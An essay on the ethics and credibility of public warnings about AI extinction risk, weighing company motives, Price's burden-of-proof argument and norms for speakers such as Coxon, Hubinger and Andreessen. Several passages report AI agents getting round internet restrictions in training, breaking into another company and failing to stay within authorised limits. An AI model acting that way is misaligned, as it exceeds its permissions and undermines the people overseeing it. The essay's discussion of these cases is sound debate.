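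California's SB 1047 does not fit well with the claim that warnings about long-term risk serve the large AI companies. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted almost every start-up, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI told Senator Wiener that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic gave the bill cautious support, but first asked for changes that included removing the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. Y Combinator and Marc Andreessen's firm also opposed the bill, partly because start-ups build on models that Meta gives away, and Meta might stop giving them away if it could be held liable. That is a reason to think the bill could have hurt small companies indirectly, but the large ones did not see it as helping them.

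OpenAI and Anthropic have since backed two other California bills. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers who volunteered, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors. If the companies were seeking regulatory capture, we would expect them to back SB 813, since large companies can easily afford certification. Regulatory capture explains their support for AB 1405 less well, since the register restricts auditors more than the companies' rivals.

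Campaign spending shows how far the companies disagree. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million and opposes strict state rules on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Brockman's donation supports Mulgan's complaint that the industry talks about risk while resisting rules, though the money was his own. Anthropic's donation is consistent with regulatory capture, since the company was paying to get rules passed, but also with sincere belief.

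Anthropic may have another commercial reason to want its rivals regulated. According to Mint, the company warned investors that a serious accident with anyone's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, even if Anthropic's models had caused no harm. Airlines have a similar interest in their competitors' maintenance. A company with this interest would support good safety rules even if they drove no competitor out of business.

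### What the companies gave up

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if industry leaders who signed the extinction statement sincerely believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to national governments. None of them did so. But an executive could sincerely believe in the danger and keep working if they thought it was some years away and that competitors would carry on regardless. A fairer test of sincerity is whether companies make smaller sacrifices when their own warnings call for them.

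Anthropic did badly on this test in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under its new policy it would do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported that the company had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing down. The new policy lets Anthropic continue when rivals are close behind, which is when a safety pledge is most likely to put a company at a disadvantage. A belief that less careful companies would take over the frontier would also justify the change, but that belief is convenient for a company about to sell shares that could value it at more than $1 trillion.

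OpenAI's conduct later in the year counts against the charge that such warnings are marketing. In August it announced that, for two weeks, it had stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, after an agent got round internet restrictions during training, it announced a much wider pause covering training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

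OpenAI gave up a flagship release while it was looking for investors, which a company that saw danger only as advertising would not do. Its pauses are weaker evidence that its executives fear extinction, because ordinary fear of lawsuits would explain most of what it did. Its agents had broken into another company, regulators and senators were investigating, and few businesses want software that goes beyond its instructions.

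Sceptics also have a commercial explanation for calls to slow down. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a suspicion that company heads want a slower pace to escape the enormous spending of a race that nobody can win. Some may well want this. But if sceptics treat warnings as marketing when they attract investment and as cost control when they slow it, the accusation fits whatever the companies do. To test it, sceptics need a prediction that could fail, for example about whether Anthropic and OpenAI will keep paying for embedded outside evaluators after their shares are on sale.

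### Interested speakers on every side

A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. If an executive would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, because warnings attract investors, the warning gives listeners no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the danger.

Reassuring claims about AI deserve the same treatment. Peter Thiel warned early that fear would lead to too much regulation of AI, and New Humanist notes that he had invested in AI companies from Palantir to OpenAI. Its essayist still takes his argument seriously, because fear has often led democracies to adopt emergency powers and keep them. Jensen Huang's estimate of 0 per cent and Andreessen's prediction of abundance also come from people who earn more if governments leave AI alone. Yann LeCun doubted the danger while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, but he was also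 a leading expert on the technology, and his employer has no bearing on whether he is right that language models are a dead end.

Some people who say that warnings about long-term risk distract from present harms have a commercial interest in saying so. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, who was Meta's head of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, among those who have made this argument. Clegg said that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate challenges. His argument was useful to Meta, which gives away powerful models and had much to lose from rules on catastrophic risk such as SB 1047. Hanna and Bender make the argument without any such interest, which is more reason to think they are sincere but doesn't make the argument more likely to be right.

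Asking for the details of a warning is more useful than guessing at the motives behind it. Benthall breaks risk down into a hazard, the things exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. He argues that people who warn of extinction are clear that everyone is exposed but vague about the hazard, which they often call simply "AI". Amodei was more specific in September, when, Mint reports, he warned that in six to twelve months an AI system might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet. He runs a company that is selling shares, and because he warned only about what AI might be able to do, he could later back away from it. Even so, security researchers can measure how much of a sealed test network such agents seize, and the twelve months end in September 2027.

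## When campaigning on long-term risk is legitimate

People who believe that AI may kill everyone usually want to say so in public, persuade others to take the danger seriously, and get the state to act. Each of these needs its own justification. A government that restricts AI burdens people who do not believe the warning, so the evidence it needs depends on how heavy that burden is. Speaking burdens other people much less, and an honest worry with some reason behind it is enough to justify it.

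People may therefore raise an alarm before they can prove that it is justified. If they are wrong, others can answer them, but nobody can answer or act on a warning that is kept private. Employees of AI companies have an additional reason to speak, because they see unreleased systems that the public does not. People who think the danger is imaginary have the same freedom to speak. Listeners do not have to believe either side, but it is harder to say what they owe to someone who raises an alarm, and how that person should behave.

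### Price's argument for a low bar

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues that warnings about long-term AI risk deserve serious attention. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday.

Price starts from the two ways of misjudging a danger, raising a false alarm and missing a real threat, and notes that their costs are rarely equal. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that an emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could be fatal. A criminal court, by contrast, lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones, which is why the prosecution has to prove its case.

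Price derives a rule from this: the worse the possible outcome, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. His main example of breaking the rule is the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the shuttle's boosters, had warned his managers six months earlier that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the eve of the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that the weather was too cold. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but gave way after a NASA official said he was "appalled". The shuttle was lost and seven people died. The officials had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was dangerous, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe.

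NASA's managers told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that the engineers he asked put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 missions flown before the shuttles retired in 2011 ended in disaster, a rate roughly in line with the engineers' estimate and more than a thousand times the managers' figure.

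Price thinks AI that could threaten the whole species should be much safer than a spacecraft, and suggests commercial aviation as a comparison. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. His other premises are that extinction would kill eight billion people rather than a spacecraft crew of seven, and that those who consider it possible include leading scientists, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

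Price concludes that the two sides carry unequal burdens of proof. Someone who says the danger deserves attention has to show only that it is not negligible, while someone who wants to set it aside has to show that it is negligible. He thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to show that. Critics must also allow for the chance that they are mistaken. Suppose a critic is 99.9 per cent sure of an argument that AI cannot cause extinction, and would put the risk at 1 per cent if the argument failed. The critic's own estimate of the risk is then at least 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, a hundred times Price's aviation figure.

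That figure is a poor benchmark for extinction risk. It is a rate per flight, so with tens of millions of flights a year it still allows several crashes, whereas humanity can go extinct only once. Passengers also accept the risk because they want to travel, and nobody has established how much risk people would accept for the benefits of AI. But Price calls the figure very crude, and his conclusion does not depend on it. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, which is 38,000 times Price's benchmark and 38 times a much laxer one of 1 in 10,000.

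Under this argument, listeners have a duty to examine the danger, but not to believe any particular estimate or to put extinction ahead of discrimination and fraud. Price himself wants people to work on short-term and long-term risks together. He placed the duty on journals and national academies partly because no institutions existed to assess the danger. Several governments now have institutes that test AI models, so editors who lack the expertise have more places to look for it.

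### The ethics of error

Price also adopts Douglas's claim that scientists must weigh the consequences of being wrong. Douglas rejects the idea that scientists could be exempt from this duty, reporting their findings and leaving the consequences to others, because society holds everyone else responsible for carelessness, as it does reckless drivers.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities. They could say how likely a batch of polio vaccine was to be free of live virus, he thought, and let others decide whether it was safe enough for children. Douglas's answer is that scientists make risky judgments long before they reach a probability. Her best-known example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue years apart disagreed about which showed tumours.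 Counting the borderline slides as cancer made dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out did. AI researchers face a similar choice when a model's output could show either deception or confusion.

On Douglas's account, this reasoning does not justify claiming more certainty about a disaster because it would be so terrible. The consequences of an error may affect how much evidence a scientist requires before accepting a claim, but they are not evidence for the claim. Fear of extinction is therefore a good reason to speak up about a 1 per cent risk, but not to report it as 10 per cent.

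### Objections

If a small probability of an enormous loss deserves attention, anyone can demand attention by claiming a bigger loss. Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" illustrates the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him handsomely the next day. Pascal does not believe him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet.

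Price calls the objection reasonable but says it does not apply to AI, because the estimates of disaster are far from tiny. That answers critics who accept the estimates, but not those who think people made them up, since a mugger could just as easily claim a 10 per cent chance of paying. It would be better to ask for something a mugger cannot supply, such as a mechanism that others can examine. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asked an American court to delay it in case it created a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists examined the warning and pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying any planets, and the collider went ahead. People who warn about AI can point to mechanisms, such as a system that pursues its task too single-mindedly, but neither they nor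 their critics have comparable evidence to settle the matter.

Price also says that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, which leads to a dispute about who the experts are. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system whose failure they predicted, but nobody has designed a superintelligence. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that Evan Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and that Jacob Coxon had three years of research experience. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, thinks most people overestimate such researchers' expertise. He says epidemiologists in the COVID-19 pandemic could rely on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, while the people who predict extinction by AI often have little experience of government, infrastructure or how complex systems fail.

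Gold's point also applies to people who dismiss the danger. An estimate of the risk of extinction combines at least three judgments: how capable AI will become, whether its developers can control it, and whether it could defeat everyone's defences. An AI researcher may know a lot about control but no more than a well-read outsider about defences such as hospitals or armies. Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power of technology companies, and drawing on a similar variety would make estimates of the risk more credible.

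False alarms also do harm. An emergency room can tolerate many of them because tests settle most cases within hours, but a false alarm about AI could last for decades, frightening people and using up trust that a better-founded warning might need later. A writer in Tech Policy Press argues that fear of the end times can lead people to do things they otherwise would not, and that less apocalyptic language could help prevent violence against the technology industry. These harms are far smaller than the loss of humanity, so they do not refute Price's argument. But they fall on people who never agreed to them, which is a reason for campaigners to state a danger no more strongly than the evidence allows.

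Critics across the political spectrum, including Oldenburg and Papyshev and the columnist in The Dossier, object that such warnings give unelected people power at the expense of public debate. The columnist complains of authority passing to "a small circle of approved experts". The objection has force when a donor pays for advisers whose views reach officials without any public argument. It has much less force against open campaigning, which is one way the public comes to deliberate at all. The objection also applies to AI companies. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, Coxon wrote that accepting the race to superintelligence was a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat system).

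Price's remedy does not fully answer the objection, because the national academies and journals he relies on are also unelected. They can tell the public how likely a disaster seems, but how much risk to accept in return for better medicines is a question of values, on which computer scientists have no more authority than anyone else.

### Effective or honest?

Scientists who warned about earlier dangers faced similar problems. In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists were in a "double ethical bind". They had to tell the whole truth, including every doubt, but they also wanted a better world, and for that they needed public support and media coverage. So, he said, they had to offer scary scenarios, make simple, dramatic statements and say little about their doubts. He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective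 and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

Opponents of climate policy have often quoted Schneider's passage without its last sentence, as if he had admitted that climate scientists exaggerate. Even the full passage concedes too much, because it treats honesty as something to balance against success. Campaigners caught hiding doubts also lose the audience their dramatic claims attracted. Schneider later gave better advice, recommending metaphors that conveyed both urgency and uncertainty. He also wanted scientists to back up short interviews with articles and books that included the qualifications.

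In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles that scientists can choose between, using the example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat in a strange town. An "issue advocate" tries to persuade the visitor to go to a particular restaurant. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are open. An "honest broker" explains all the options and leaves the choice to the visitor. A "pure scientist" might offer only general information about nutrition. Pielke considers all four roles legitimate, but he objects to "stealth" advocates, who claim to report only the science while steering the listener towards the policy they prefer.

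By this standard, scientists may campaign for a pause in AI development as long as they say that they are campaigning. Yoshua Bengio does this and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises research without recommending policies. He can do both if readers can always tell which role he is speaking in, though some will suspect that his campaigning influences his work as chair. Pielke thinks honest brokering usually takes a committee of people with different views, and the report's large international group of authors offers some protection against this influence.

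### Four working norms

These arguments suggest four norms for anyone who makes public claims about AI's future. Speakers should state how confident they are, because high stakes can justify speaking but not overstating the probability. They should say whether they are making a forecast or describing a scenario, since the dramatic stories that Schneider thought the press wanted are easy to mistake for predictions. They should disclose who pays them and what they own, so that listeners can look harder at claims that benefit the speaker. They should also say what would change their minds, so that others can look for it. The norms do not require a speaker to be neutral or to turn out to be right.

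### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that AI companies would soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", and that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

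Coxon stated the claim about superhuman systems as a certainty, without a probability or a precise date, so he did badly on confidence. His claim about what AI developers believe is testimony that other insiders could confirm or deny, and two confirmed it. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee whom Newport quotes, wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Hubinger said much the same. But "the people building AI" also include some who think the danger is remote, such as Yann LeCun, so Coxon should have written "many of the people". He also said that executives who speak carefully to the press express fear in private, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, but outsiders cannot check that.

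Coxon's accusation that "neither company is acting responsibly" was the one most likely to mislead, because many of the millions who saw the post probably took it to mean specific misconduct. In an interview the day after the post, Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it was not enough to withstand the pressure on it. He considered it irresponsible to take part in the race at all.

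Coxon's disclosure was good at first. He told Mills that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and that he still had equity in OpenAI. A slowdown would probably reduce the value of that equity, so holding it does not make his warning suspect in any simple way. On 9 November the political scientist Rob Reich asked him at Stanford whether the stake hurt his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed it was "blood money" and said "I like money, bro". After public ridicule he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He did not say which ones. If he campaigns for groups he funds, he should disclose that too.

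Coxon does not seem to have said what evidence would make him less afraid. He told the Stanford audience that he was unsure whether he had been right to leave and might return to an AI company, but this doubt was about his career rather than the danger. His November warning was more specific than his first. He told the news agency AFP that if AI began to improve itself and people did not understand it, the result could be "highly dangerous, highly advanced AI systems by the end of 2027". This is closer to a scenario than a forecast, because it describes a possible outcome that depends on two conditions.

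In Pielke's terms, Coxon is an open advocate. He called for agreements between companies and perhaps a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, and he now says that only political action will slow the companies down. His campaign is legitimate, but in his first posts he expressed more certainty than he had justified to his readers.

### Hubinger's estimate

Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from leading AI companies since 2023. One difference it found this time was the public support of Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

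Gold calls it "wildly irresponsible" to publish such a number without evidence behind it. He accepts that people should warn the public and explain how things could go wrong, but thinks they can do so without a probability. He is right that many people will hear "10 per cent" from someone with Hubinger's job title as a measurement. But a warning without a number can be read in very different ways. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. "AI poses a serious risk of extinction" would leave readers at least as uncertain about what Hubinger believed.

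A number is therefore better than a vague phrase if the speaker says what kind of number it is. Hubinger did part of this by writing "I personally think". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he later described the risk from today's models as low. RMF24's *Sztuczna inteligencja unicestwi ludzkość?* reports that he was worried about superintelligence emerging from AI systems that improve themselves, a process he said was moving faster than expected. These additions explained how the risk could arise, but far fewer people will have seen them than saw the figure. He could also have given a range and said whether the estimate assumed that companies would carry on as they are.

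His statement about whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling superintelligence deserves more weight than his numerical estimate. The question is within his expertise, and his answer reflected badly on his employer, which was about to sell shares to the public. His answer also suggests that a convincing plan might lower his estimate.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is open advocacy too, and he published it on his venture capital firm's website, so readers could see his interests. He did worse on the other norms. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote his belief that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", whether nature or technology created it. He gives no probability, and nothing could refute the claim, because if a technology caused a disaster he could say that more technology would repair it. His descriptions of opponents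 also discourage argument. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that he often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and treats optimism as a moral duty.

The manifesto does contain a warning that Price's rule should protect. Andreessen writes that slowing AI will cause preventable deaths, which he calls a form of murder. About 60 million people die each year, so a technology that prevented 1 per cent of those deaths would save 600,000 lives a year. Someone who dismisses that loss without examining it makes the mistake that Price attributes to *Nature*. But Andreessen states the benefit as a certainty and wants to set aside a danger that could kill far more people. He therefore carries the heavier burden of proof, and he does little to meet it.

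MIRI writes with equal certainty in the other direction. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote its claim that superintelligence "will be able to destroy us". That claim breaks the norm on confidence unless MIRI also states how sure it is. The stakes strengthen MIRI's case for being heard, but it still has to state its doubts.

### A flat dismissal

The day after Hubinger's post, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". This was the first of three short points meant to clarify an earlier essay. He does not dismiss every danger from AI, as his title shows, and he may well be right about the companies' present methods. But the sentence gives no date or degree of confidence, so a reader cannot tell whether he means that the companies will not succeed this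 year or that they never will. The second claim needs far more support.

Newport's claim, even if right, would not be enough to dismiss the risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that AI can become very dangerous without exceeding every human ability and "just needs to surpass enough of them", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A sceptic therefore also has to explain why systems that are superhuman only at some things, such as hacking, could not cause a catastrophe.

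Jensen Huang's "0% chance" that the world will end in 2030 is better on one norm, because it gives a date and a number. A very low figure for a single year is easy to defend, but by saying zero, Huang rules out any possibility that he is wrong.

A sceptic can satisfy the norms without conceding much. They could put the risk this century well below 1 per cent, explain why, and name a result that would raise their estimate, such as an AI system evading repeated shutdown attempts outside a test. David Levy's 1968 bet on computer chess was scepticism of this kind.
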